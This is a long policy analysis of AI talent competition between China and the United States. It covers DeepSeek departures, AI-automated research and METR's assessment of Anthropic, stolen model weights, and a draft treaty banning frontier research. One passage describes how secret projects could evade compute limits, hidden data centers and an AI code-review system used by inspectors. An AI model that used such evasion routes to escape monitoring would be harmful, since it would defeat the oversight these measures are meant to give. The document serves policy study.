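Chinese AI researchers change jobs often, which gives some idea of what a laboratory loses when they leave. DeepSeek's departures are the best documented. Of the nearly 300 contributors to its V4 paper of April 2026, ten (about 3 percent) had left the company, according to KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures*.

Turnover was higher at the center of the company. PEdaily's *DeepSeek无人创业* (2026) gives the following moves:

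- Luo Fuli, a main contributor to V3, joined the phone and car maker Xiaomi in November 2025.
- Wang Bingxuan, a main author of DeepSeek's first language model, joined Tencent at the end of 2025.
- Ruan Chong joined the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai as chief scientist in January 2026.
- Guo Daya, a main author of the R1 paper, joined ByteDance in April 2026.

All four were on the Key Team, so the team lost at least 13 percent of its members to other employers in about six months. The update's count of 31 doesn't reflect these departures, because DeepSeek still lists former employees as authors. PEdaily nevertheless considers turnover among the core researchers fairly low.

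The losses didn't visibly stop DeepSeek. V4 is poor evidence of this, because the people who left had helped build it. The V4-Flash update at the end of July is better evidence, because it came more than three months after the last of these four moves. Guo had gone by then, but DeepSeek still reported a large improvement from further post-training, the kind of work that produced R1. However, 17 other core contributors to R1 had worked on the method with him, and some of the work on the update may have been done before he left. DeepSeek might also have improved faster if all four had stayed.

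DeepSeek is also growing, and in June it announced that it wanted to at least double the size of every department (Hale, 2026, *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'*). New employees can quickly fill vacancies, but they can't immediately replace someone who remembers why the team rejected a design two years earlier.

According to 万 (2026), in *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂*, Liang told investors in the first half of 2026 that money and other resources were easy to get, but that team stability was the one interest he could not give up and probably the biggest risk. In the leaked minutes, he instead blamed DeepSeek's lag on a lack of computing power. Both statements can be true if chips explain the present gap and losing the team would create a new one. He also had a reason to stress stability to investors, because he wanted them to promise not to poach his staff.

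DeepSeek's stock options seem to have kept staff from leaving so far. The company granted them when it raised outside money, and PEdaily has heard of very few departures since. DeepSeek is valued at more than 500 billion yuan, about $70 billion, and has only a few hundred employees. If 400 people held a tenth of the shares, the average stake would be worth about $17 million. A foreign laboratory would have to outbid that stake and also get the researcher past the exit controls.

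Other Chinese laboratories have lost more people. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed team, which builds the company's main models, within a year. About 30 of them went to Tencent, many to work on the software and data systems behind large training runs. Specialists in China now earn up to 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) a year. A recruiter quoted in Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026) thinks ByteDance's losses look dramatic mainly because it employs so many AI specialists. Neither report measures how the moves affected ByteDance's or Tencent's models.

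Lin Junyang, who led the technical side of Alibaba's Qwen models, resigned in March 2026 and started a company two months later. 万 reports that investors soon valued it at $2 billion, although it had no product and had not announced a name. The valuation shows how much investors will pay for one person's reputation, but it doesn't measure how much worse Qwen became without him.

These cases are an imperfect guide to what would happen if the same people went abroad. Tencent, Xiaomi and ByteDance gained what DeepSeek lost, so China as a whole lost little, and may have gained if methods spread faster between its companies. If Guo had gone to California, neither DeepSeek nor ByteDance would have had him. Still, a year-long wave of departures has not visibly crippled any of these laboratories. No researcher is known to have done for a Chinese AI company what Liang Mong-song did for SMIC's chip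 production.

A foreign government would therefore probably have to remove all or a large part of a team to slow a laboratory like DeepSeek for long. Exit controls make it difficult to remove even one senior person.

### Methods already in print

Moving researchers also doesn't remove what they have already published. Even if everyone who wrote the V3 and R1 papers moved to the United States, anyone could still read how V3 balances its experts and how R1 learns without a critic. Scientific American reports that DeepSeek added technical details to the R1 paper at the referees' request, including the kinds of data it had used.

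DeepSeek has continued to publish since the departures began. It released V4 with a technical report and a license that lets anyone use and modify the model, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*. This limits what Beijing can achieve with its exit controls, because engineers in San Francisco can download the report even if Beijing stops V4's researchers from explaining the model at a conference there.

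The only knowledge still worth protecting is what DeepSeek's papers leave out, such as failed experiments and the exact recipe for the training data. An employer who hires a DeepSeek researcher gets access to that knowledge, but it loses value as methods change, and the researcher's former colleagues still have it.

Publication may become less common. ChinaTalk notes that other Chinese laboratories have recently been moving away from open release. If they also stop describing their methods, their researchers will know more that outsiders can't learn any other way, which will make it more worthwhile to hire them or to stop them from leaving China.

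The leading American companies keep most of their methods secret, so a researcher who leaves one of them for China can bring more new knowledge than a DeepSeek author could bring to America. This makes the 41 people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who now work for American companies especially important. Chinese exit controls don't apply to them unless they return to China.

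## Automated research: when compute can supply research labor

Visas, salaries and exit controls affect only human researchers. AI systems now do part of the research at the leading laboratories, and a laboratory can get more of this labor by running more copies of a model on more chips. A shortage of chips then also limits research labor, and where human researchers work may matter less.

### Turning chips into researchers

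If AI can do nearly every research task, a laboratory's total research labor is

total labor = L + νZ

Research labor is the sum L + νZ, where L is the number of human researchers and Z is the number of chips that run AI researchers. Each chip does the work of ν human researchers, and ν rises as models become more efficient. The sum comes from Tadepalli, who compares efficiency gains to growth in the population of automated researchers.

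Suppose two states each have 1,000 human researchers. The leader runs AI researchers on 100,000 chips and the rival on 10,000.

| Work per chip (in human researchers) | Leader's total labor | Rival's total labor | Leader's advantage | Rival's loss of labor if half its people leave |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 1,100 | 1,010 | 1.1-fold | 50% |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 1.8-fold | 45% |
| 0.1 | 11,000 | 2,000 | 5.5-fold | 25% |
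| 1 | 101,000 | 11,000 | 9.2-fold | 5% |

While chips do little research, the two states have almost equal research labor. Once ten chips can do the work of one researcher, the leader has 5.5 times as much research labor as the rival, even though neither has hired anyone. Losing half its researchers then reduces the rival's research labor by a quarter instead of half.

Both states also need chips to test ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With equal labor, ten times the compute makes the leader's software progress 2.8 times as fast as the rival's. With 5.5 times the labor as well, it is 7.2 times as fast. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that companies with more compute could run more AI researchers and so widen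 their lead even if the compute ratio stayed the same.

The table's values for ν are illustrative. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI for their own research, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest to the present.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has made the most detailed attempt to measure how much AI speeds up research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain,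 and a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

The main evidence METR could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025 the company's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

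METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Anthropic did not pay METR, but it had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to unreleased models.

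METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). Outsiders therefore can't tell how much slower Anthropic would have been with fewer chips or fewer people, which is what a government choosing between the two would most like to know.

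### Was it labor or compute?

Tadepalli doubts that AI labor caused most of the acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their additional ideas. By Greenblatt's formula, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labor to double its speed through labor alone. If it also added compute, it would only need to double both, and compute would account for 45 percent of the gain. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once this additional compute is counted. METR's statement about training compute doesn't settle the question, because most research compute goes to experiments. Tadepalli concludes that the result supports limiting research compute.

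Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that added labor had made research at Anthropic about twice as fast without the company running short of compute. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, though compute could still become a bottleneck later. His argument works only if compute did not cause much of the acceleration, but Anthropic's spending on compute was growing very quickly at the time. A rival with a fixed stock of chips might reach the bottleneck much sooner.

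AI labor may also have had little to do with the acceleration. After METR published its assessment, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models had started improving about twice as fast in 2024. Reasoning models arrived around then, and nobody credited coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models show a similar change in late 2025, perhaps only because the company benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. METR also thinks that factors other than AI influenced the acceleration in late 2025, so the two accounts differ mainly about what has happened since.

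### Google DeepMind's steadier progress

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

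The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more enthusiastic in an interview published on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next models. AI could do much of this work without speeding up overall progress if new improvements were also becoming harder to find. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement to replace the October figures, so they remain the better evidence about speed.

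Google DeepMind has plenty of chips and can use its own frontier models. If its report is right, having both does not automatically make research faster. Its employees still had to guide most of the work, and a rival that gave its researchers similar tools could expect to need people to guide the work too.

### The tasks that people still do

Simply adding human and automated labor exaggerates what chips can do while some tasks still require people. In Tadepalli's fuller model, AI can do a share α of research tasks, and total labor is

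total labor = [α^(1/σ) × X^ρ + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

X is the automated labor, νZ in the earlier equation. Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. The formula applies when α is below X/(L + X). Above that point, people and AI can share the remaining work freely, and total labor is again L + X.

If ten chips do the work of one person but AI can do only half the tasks, the rival in the example still has total labor worth 2,000 researchers, because its chips supply just enough labor for that half. The leader's total falls from 11,000 to about 4,300, because most of its additional AI labor goes into tasks that no longer limit the research. Its advantage shrinks from 5.5-fold to about 2.1-fold. Even with unlimited chips, the leader's 1,000 people could achieve no more than about 5,900 researchers working without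 AI. If AI could do 80 percent of the tasks, that limit would be about 62,000.

Cunningham and colleagues explain how automation might cause a burst of progress that then fades. Suppose a model's development depends on two processes that use equal amounts of compute. If AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one but can't improve the other, the total falls by at most half. Some gains also have a ceiling. Software that uses a chip at 50 percent of its potential can get at most twice as fast. They expect AI to help most where results take little compute to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new network designs, which take a lot of compute to test.

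### Experiments and data

An automated researcher that proposes a new design still needs chips to test it. Tadepalli's October paper leaves out both experiment and training compute, so it doesn't show whether these compute needs would stop the acceleration. Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict, so they don't settle the question either. If experiments are the bottleneck, a laboratory with few chips would have to choose between running more AI researchers and testing what they propose, and more automated labor would mostly add untested ideas.

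Good data might also run short. Epoch AI thinks most software progress might come from better data. Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek was short of data prepared by people. AI can generate and check large numbers of programming problems, but work is harder to automate when only an expert can judge the answer.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI research could keep accelerating with no additional chips or people only if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index made that research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, though they think the figure has been rising. They published in September, before METR, where Cunningham works, released its findings about Anthropic.

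Tadepalli separates two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration in research. The compute needed to run models must fall fast enough, and models must take over human tasks fast enough. A return of 1 means that doubling cumulative research doubles the supply of automated labor, for the first condition, or the limit that human staffing places on research, for the second. Both returns must be above 1. He estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for the tasks AI can do (0.60 to 8.22). The acceleration sustains itself in 49 percent of his simulations. Almost half of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress.

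A self-sustaining acceleration could let a rival progress quickly on the chips it already has, but not necessarily catch up, because progress would be fastest for whoever had the best models and the most chips to run them. Cunningham and colleagues describe another loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Export controls weaken that loop for Chinese companies, since more revenue doesn't help much if they can't buy chips with it.

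### Open and stolen models

A rival can also gain skilled labor by obtaining a capable model, without recruiting anyone. If a company releases a model with open weights, or someone steals the weights of a closed one, the rival gets a model that took many researchers and a great deal of compute to build. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up roughly 700 gigabytes at 8 bits each, which fits on a portable drive. Visa rules and exit controls can't stop the transfer of a file, and once the rival has the weights, it can run as many copies as its chips allow.

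Suppose the rival's own model does 0.01 researchers' work per chip, while the leader's does 0.1. Running its own model on 10,000 chips, the rival has total labor equivalent to 1,100 researchers. With a stolen copy of the leader's model, it has 2,000, as if it had hired 900 more people. Few recruitment programs could match that. But the leader has 11,000 with the same model, because it has more chips and the rival doesn't gain any by stealing the model.

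Efficiency gains then reduce the computing power needed to run the copy. *The Price of Progress* estimates a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, 10,000 chips could do after two years what would take 90,000 today. The rival would have almost as much labor as the leader started with, although the leader would have advanced further by then. Huawei's chips are also better suited to running models than to pretraining them.

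Open models from abroad probably add less to China's research labor than stolen ones would. Epoch AI notes that many companies releasing open models are already Chinese, and that open models have trailed the frontier by a fairly constant margin. American companies can also keep their strongest models for their own research. A state without a strong laboratory of its own would gain more from open weights than China would, if it had chips.

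A stolen frontier model could write code and suggest experiments, but it might lack some of what its developers knew. For example, it might contain no information about which designs had failed in the company's largest tests, unless that information had been in its training data.

### How long human researchers will matter

In late 2026 people still do the most important parts of model training, so policies aimed at them can have some effect. Partial automation could make people more valuable to a laboratory with many chips. In the example where AI can do half the tasks, losing half their researchers would cut the leader's research labor by 44 percent and the rival's by 32 percent. The leader loses more because it has so much automated labor that its people are the bottleneck. If each state hired away the other's researchers, it could therefore hurt the leader more.

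This changes once AI can do nearly everything. If ten chips then do the work of one person, a rival that loses half its people loses 25 percent of its labor, while the leader would lose only 5 percent. If efficiency triples each year, the rival's loss would also fall to 5 percent in about two years, even with no additional chips. Chip controls would delay this, because a rival with less automated labor depends on its people for longer.

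It is very uncertain when that period might begin. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic's model Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. The extrapolation extends one company's internal trend, and Google DeepMind's steady progress is a reason not to expect every laboratory to follow it. Still, a policy aimed at researchers could lose most of its effect within a few years, so a government can't count on it for decades. Keeping foreign students out of doctoral programs would take effect especially slowly, since a student who started in 2027 would usually finish in the 2030s.

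Unpublished knowledge may stay valuable longer than research skill. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it thought the information, much of which Anthropic's employees know, could help competitors. A rival with many automated researchers could rediscover some of it, but only by using compute to repeat the experiments. One person who already knows the results could still save a state short of chips months of work.

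## Proposals that target researchers instead of hardware

A government that wants to keep experts out of a rival's AI program can pay them to do other work, hire them itself, or agree with the rival to ban the research. Governments have paid and hired weapons scientists for this reason. A ban on frontier AI research exists only as a draft treaty, and it would bind the country that proposed it as well as its rival.

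### Paying experts to do other work

The International Science and Technology Center opened in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs and in touch with foreign colleagues, so they would be less likely to help other countries build weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the center as a precedent for keeping track of AI researchers and giving them other work.

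How much such a program achieves depends on what else the other country lacks. In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a biodefense scholar explains that a state can't build a nuclear weapon without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, however many physicists it hires. So employing Soviet nuclear scientists was a second safeguard, after the controls on material.

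Biological weapons have no material barrier that high, and practical know-how matters more. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how a Soviet institute sent detailed instructions and samples to another facility, whose staff still couldn't make the product. They succeeded only after scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the methods to the new site took three more years. Some of the knowledge was held by whole teams and tended to be lost when a team broke up.

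AI seems to fall between the two cases. A state with half the uranium it needs for a bomb can't build one, but a laboratory with half the chips it wants can still train a good model, and skilled researchers can improve it. Containing experts should therefore add more to a chip embargo than it added to controls on uranium. But AI laboratories publish many of their methods, so they probably depend less on a few individuals than the Soviet weapons facilities did. If teams also hold the knowledge in AI, hiring one member gives the recruiter only part of it and leaves most of it with the rival. That fits DeepSeek's experience after four of its core researchers left.

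The center could help scientists whose country no longer needed them or could barely pay them. Chinese AI researchers are in demand and well paid, with specialists earning up to $2.8 million a year, so few would accept money to stop. Payment would make more sense after a ban had put researchers out of work, and Scher and colleagues cite the center as a precedent for that situation. Paying 5,000 people $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, about half of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

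### Hiring the rival's researchers

When a state recruits a rival's researcher, the rival loses an expert and the recruiter gains one. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute and the same number of researchers, and that researchers and compute have equal weight in research effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If a tenth of the rival's researchers move to the leader, the rival's research effort falls by about 5 percent and the leader's rises by about 5 percent. About half of the change in their relative position comes from the leader's gain, which would not occur if a program only paid the rival's researchers to stop working.

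Rehman (2025), in *The Battle for Brilliant Minds*, argues that talent policy matters far more than chip controls and that the United States should weaken rivals by drawing their experts away. His main warning is the case of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist whom the United States expelled in 1955 after officials falsely accused him of espionage. Qian went on to found China's missile and space programs. Rehman also describes a more recent missed opportunity, when more than 100,000 information technology specialists left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Most settled in Central Asia or countries such as Georgia and Armenia, largely because Western governments would not give them visas. Russia has since tempted some back with cheap mortgages and exemptions from the draft.

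Qian's case is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because China had very few people with his experience in 1955, while today it trains AI researchers in large numbers. The Russian case is a closer comparison, since it involved many skilled people who had already decided to leave and needed only somewhere to go.

*Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly recommends that the United States widen its lead over China in talent as well as compute. The Washington Times (2025) quotes its support for a "weaponized brain drain of China's top AI researchers". CNAS would require the recruits to work in nonsensitive areas. China would still lose them, but the United States would gain much less, and a leading researcher has little reason to emigrate for a job away from the frontier.

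American policy has partly worked against recruitment. *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026) argues that openness is the main American strength and that recent restrictions have reduced it. CNN's McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong counted at least 85 scientists, only a few of whom worked on AI, who left jobs in the United States for full-time posts at Chinese institutions from the start of 2024 into 2025.

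One objection to recruiting a rival's researchers is that they could pass secrets home, either willingly or because officials there threaten their relatives. The American government acted on a broader version of this concern on 12 June 2026, when BIS told Anthropic that it needed a license to let any foreign person use its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, including for its own foreign employees. BIS lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation.

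Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* replies that laboratories can manage the risk the way defense and chip companies have for decades. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Companies therefore write plans for who may see what, and check people more thoroughly as their access increases. Most employees at an AI laboratory would need only a basic check. Those who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would have their foreign contacts examined more closely, and the few who can copy a model's weights would need the strictest review.

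This would work well for a Canadian or French researcher. Chinese recruits would face more obstacles because China lacks the exemptions from some license requirements that partner countries have. A laboratory would have to apply for a license for each Chinese employee who needed controlled technology, and keep that person away from it while the application was pending. American policy is to refuse these applications if they involve data related to weapons. The people a recruitment policy is most meant to draw from China are therefore the hardest to employ on the most sensitive work, although Just Security predicts that few jobs will involve it.

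China's exit controls also limit recruitment, so the policy can do more to keep Chinese researchers who are already abroad than to attract those at home. Rehman proposes green cards for everyone who earns a doctorate in science or engineering at an American university. He also proposes family reunification for the most valuable foreign experts, which would make threats against their relatives less effective. Finally, he would forbid American citizens to work for Chinese AI companies. This ban would resemble the 2022 rule on chipmaking engineers, but it would not cover the many researchers in American laboratories who aren't citizens.

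### A draft ban on frontier research

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California instead want to stop every country, including the United States, from building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) until someone knows how to do so safely. They think building it before then would probably lead to human extinction. Their draft treaty would put the United States and China jointly in charge, and they acknowledge that neither government is willing to sign it yet.

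The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of what DeepSeek-V3's main run used. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with chips equal to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

The proposal would also restrict four kinds of research: better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train it across scattered sites or evade the compute limits, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. An international body would decide which projects in these fields to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars, would remain legal as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

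Each country would need an agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighboring fields, punishes violations and gives people a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. To check on one another, the United States and China could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations.

Targeting researchers is practical only if frontier AI depends on few people. Scher and colleagues estimate how many by counting contributors to well-known models: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Llama 3, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2. The total is 2,708. Anthropic, xAI and others don't publish comparable lists, so Scher and colleagues estimate about 5,000 for all top companies.

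The group of researchers critical to frontier AI is probably much smaller than the field as a whole. David Luan, who ran Amazon's laboratory for advanced AI, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with "a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop a frontier model. Wider definitions could include the about 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, the nearly one million who work for the main chip companies, or the tens of millions who may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

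The contributor lists are a rough guide, since DeepSeek's includes people who prepared data or worked in business. They also go out of date. The three Chinese lists contain 544 names, but DeepSeek's 2026 V4 paper alone lists nearly 300. Luan's figure is one employer's opinion about whom to trust, so it doesn't measure how many others could do the job given the chance.

### Why the treaty limits both chips and research

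Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but consider it necessary here because better methods would otherwise make the limit on chips ineffective. They use the estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, in about four years a training run of 10²² FLOP, which would need no approval, could produce a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. Sixteen H100s can complete a 10²² FLOP run in about a week. If methods improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the limit would be out of date in two years.

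A single discovery could weaken the limit suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer was worth about two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need so few chips that counting them would no longer help.

A research ban without chip limits would fail too, because developers could keep building larger models with existing methods. The treaty restricts chip research partly because more efficient chips use less electricity, which would make a secret data center harder to find.

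Chip limits also make the research ban easier to enforce, though mainly for large experiments. About half of the published innovations in Barnett's 2025 study needed eight H100s or fewer, and anyone could own sixteen without monitoring. Inspectors probably couldn't detect experiments that small. They would have a better chance of catching someone who needed a large cluster to test whether an idea worked at scale.

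### Twenty-eight ways to check compliance

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher lists 28 measures that could show whether countries are obeying a research ban. Eight would uncover secret projects, 12 would apply to organizations that have declared themselves, and five would monitor how known chips are used. The other three would keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

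The first proposal listed for secret projects is to pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. Its program gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to an informant's family. But a state could make that offer hard to accept by requiring researchers and their relatives to get approval for foreign travel.

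The preferred measure for a declared laboratory is automated code review. The laboratory would submit its code, experiment logs and research documents to an AI system, which would tell inspectors only whether it had found forbidden research. This would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would need proof that the laboratory had submitted everything and that nobody had tricked the system.

Inspectors could also examine the code for every large training run. A secret team might discover a better method on a few hidden chips and then need a large monitored cluster to make full use of it. If inspectors found an unpublished method in the code, it would reveal that someone had been doing forbidden research. This check relies on some methods being most valuable at large scale, and it fails if the team's hidden cluster is large enough to make full use of the method.

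Written assurances would be much cheaper. At least five employees from different divisions might sign a statement that their company was doing no restricted research, and each signer would be at risk if the statement were false. Scher expects this to fail against a highly competent adversary. International inspectors could also arrive at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its members demand such inspections, but no member has ever done so.

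Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties, stigma and lost investment would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, and calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, a drop to 10 percent would extend the four years in the example above to about 42. Progress would probably slow less than that, because a smaller field duplicates less work. If the speed of progress were proportional to the square root of research effort, the limit would last about 13 years.

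### How the restrictions could fail

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett expects that restraining it for more than a few months would require some restrictions on research. Those restrictions could fail if researchers move to countries that refuse to cooperate, or if a government won't open its classified programs to foreign inspectors. Even if that government has no secret AI project, its rivals can't confirm this and may start projects of their own.

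Automated research would be a more basic problem. If AI systems could do the research, restrictions on researchers would have much less effect, because a secret project would need chips and a capable model but hardly any experts. Scher also considers hidden data centers the hardest problem, especially once research is automated.

Barnett responds to doubts about enforcement by arguing that few people can advance the frontier, so a government would find it hard to recruit them for a secret program without anyone noticing. This argument is strongest for a large project that needs well-known researchers, and weaker for a state that quietly trains its own, as DeepSeek did with recent graduates. Even if a country noticed that a rival's researchers had disappeared, it might not learn what they were doing.

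Barnett rates failed research restrictions as difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress as almost impossible. A government can't make people forget a published method, though it can strengthen a weak inspection system.

### Academic freedom, discrimination and retaliation

A ban on publishing and teaching would heavily affect universities. Scher and colleagues reply that it would cover only a narrow part of the field and point to earlier limits on dangerous research. Biologists agreed at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, not to perform certain genetic experiments. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment it is created.

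Neither precedent fits AI well. The biologists set their own rules, and the nuclear law applied to knowledge that few people outside government had. Thousands of people already know how to train large models, and a better training method often helps a medical model as much as a general one, so it would be hard to define which research to restrict. The Supreme Court has also never decided whether the nuclear secrecy rule is constitutional when private citizens develop the information themselves. It might have in 1979, but the government dropped its case against a publisher.

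Security checks on researchers could turn into discrimination against people of Chinese origin. Rehman warns against using such checks for racial profiling, although he also wants Chinese-born AI scientists to go through a "draconian" naturalization and clearance process before they can stay in the country. Just Security's proposal handles this risk better because it looks at conduct, such as regular travel to certain countries or business ties there, and does not exclude anyone for nationality alone. This is fairer than a ban, but it would still affect people with family in China more than their colleagues. Getting it wrong could do a lot of harm, since about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 had been born or educated abroad.

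Measures against researchers also invite retaliation. In his essay, Rehman recounts an American plan in 1944 to shoot the German physicist Werner Heisenberg if he seemed close to building a bomb. He suggests that the United States might have to reconsider such methods if a rival were clearly winning the race to human-level AI. He also worries that China could abduct or harm American researchers. Treating foreign scientists as legitimate targets would increase that danger.

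Job offers are much less provocative, and China has made them to foreign experts for years. But a bidding war might hurt the United States more, because its companies keep more of their methods secret. The Australian Institute of International Affairs argues that open societies should keep researchers through better funding, a sense of civic purpose and carefully designed security rules, rather than copy Beijing's travel controls. A treaty that bound both sides would give neither a reason to retaliate, though its monitoring powers could help a government persecute its own scientists. Scher and colleagues admit this risk but think that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would threaten freedom more.

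### Comparing the possible targets

Nobody has published a direct comparison of the groups that such policies might target, so every rating in this table is an inference from the evidence on each group. The ratings treat China as the rival.

| Group | Scarcity | Reachable from outside China? | Time to replace | Knowledge already public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core model teams in China | Moderate | Rarely | Up to 3 years | Much of it |
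| Engineers who run very large training systems | High | Mainly those abroad | Several years, or longer without large clusters | Little |
| Chipmaking engineers | Very high for EUV machines | Sometimes | A decade or more for EUV | The science, but not the practice |
| Chinese researchers at American companies | High | Yes | Several years | Little |
| Students | Low | Yes, through visas | 4 to 6 years | Nearly all of it |

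Core model teams get the most attention but look like a poor target. Foreign recruiters would struggle to reach most of DeepSeek's staff, and the company has already published much of what they know. The three years in the table come from Liang Wenfeng's forecast for the wider talent shortage.

Engineers who run very large training systems are probably harder to replace, because new ones need large clusters to learn on. Restricting chips and keeping these engineers away from China would therefore reinforce each other. This judgment is less certain than the others, since no source gives the number of these engineers or the time it takes to train them.

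Scher and colleagues estimate that only a few thousand researchers may be crucial to chipmaking, out of nearly a million people at the main hardware companies. Even fewer people know how to build a complete EUV machine. Their employers could try to keep them with better pay or retirement terms, but any effect on Chinese AI models would take many years.

Chinese researchers at American AI companies have scarce skills and unpublished knowledge, and American policy can affect them directly. The best way to keep them out of a Chinese program is probably to give them secure residence and interesting work. Most of the researchers the Carnegie Endowment followed for six years stayed in the United States, but harsh security rules could push such researchers toward the Chinese program the rules were meant to weaken.

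Restricting Chinese students would be the least targeted measure. Their enrollment at American universities peaked at 372,000 in 2019, across all subjects, and very few of them would ever have worked on a frontier model. China could train many of the excluded students itself. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas* found that the number of new AI doctorates per year in its data grew almost eightfold between 2015 and 2023, and that 79 percent of people with Chinese doctorates now work in China. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education.

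Admitting students doesn't guarantee that they will stay. The *Atlas* finds that Chinese researchers who go home tend to do so 7 to 10 years later. Carnegie's six years may therefore be too short to show how many will eventually leave. Someone who finishes a doctorate in 2026 might not decide whether to leave until 2033 or later.
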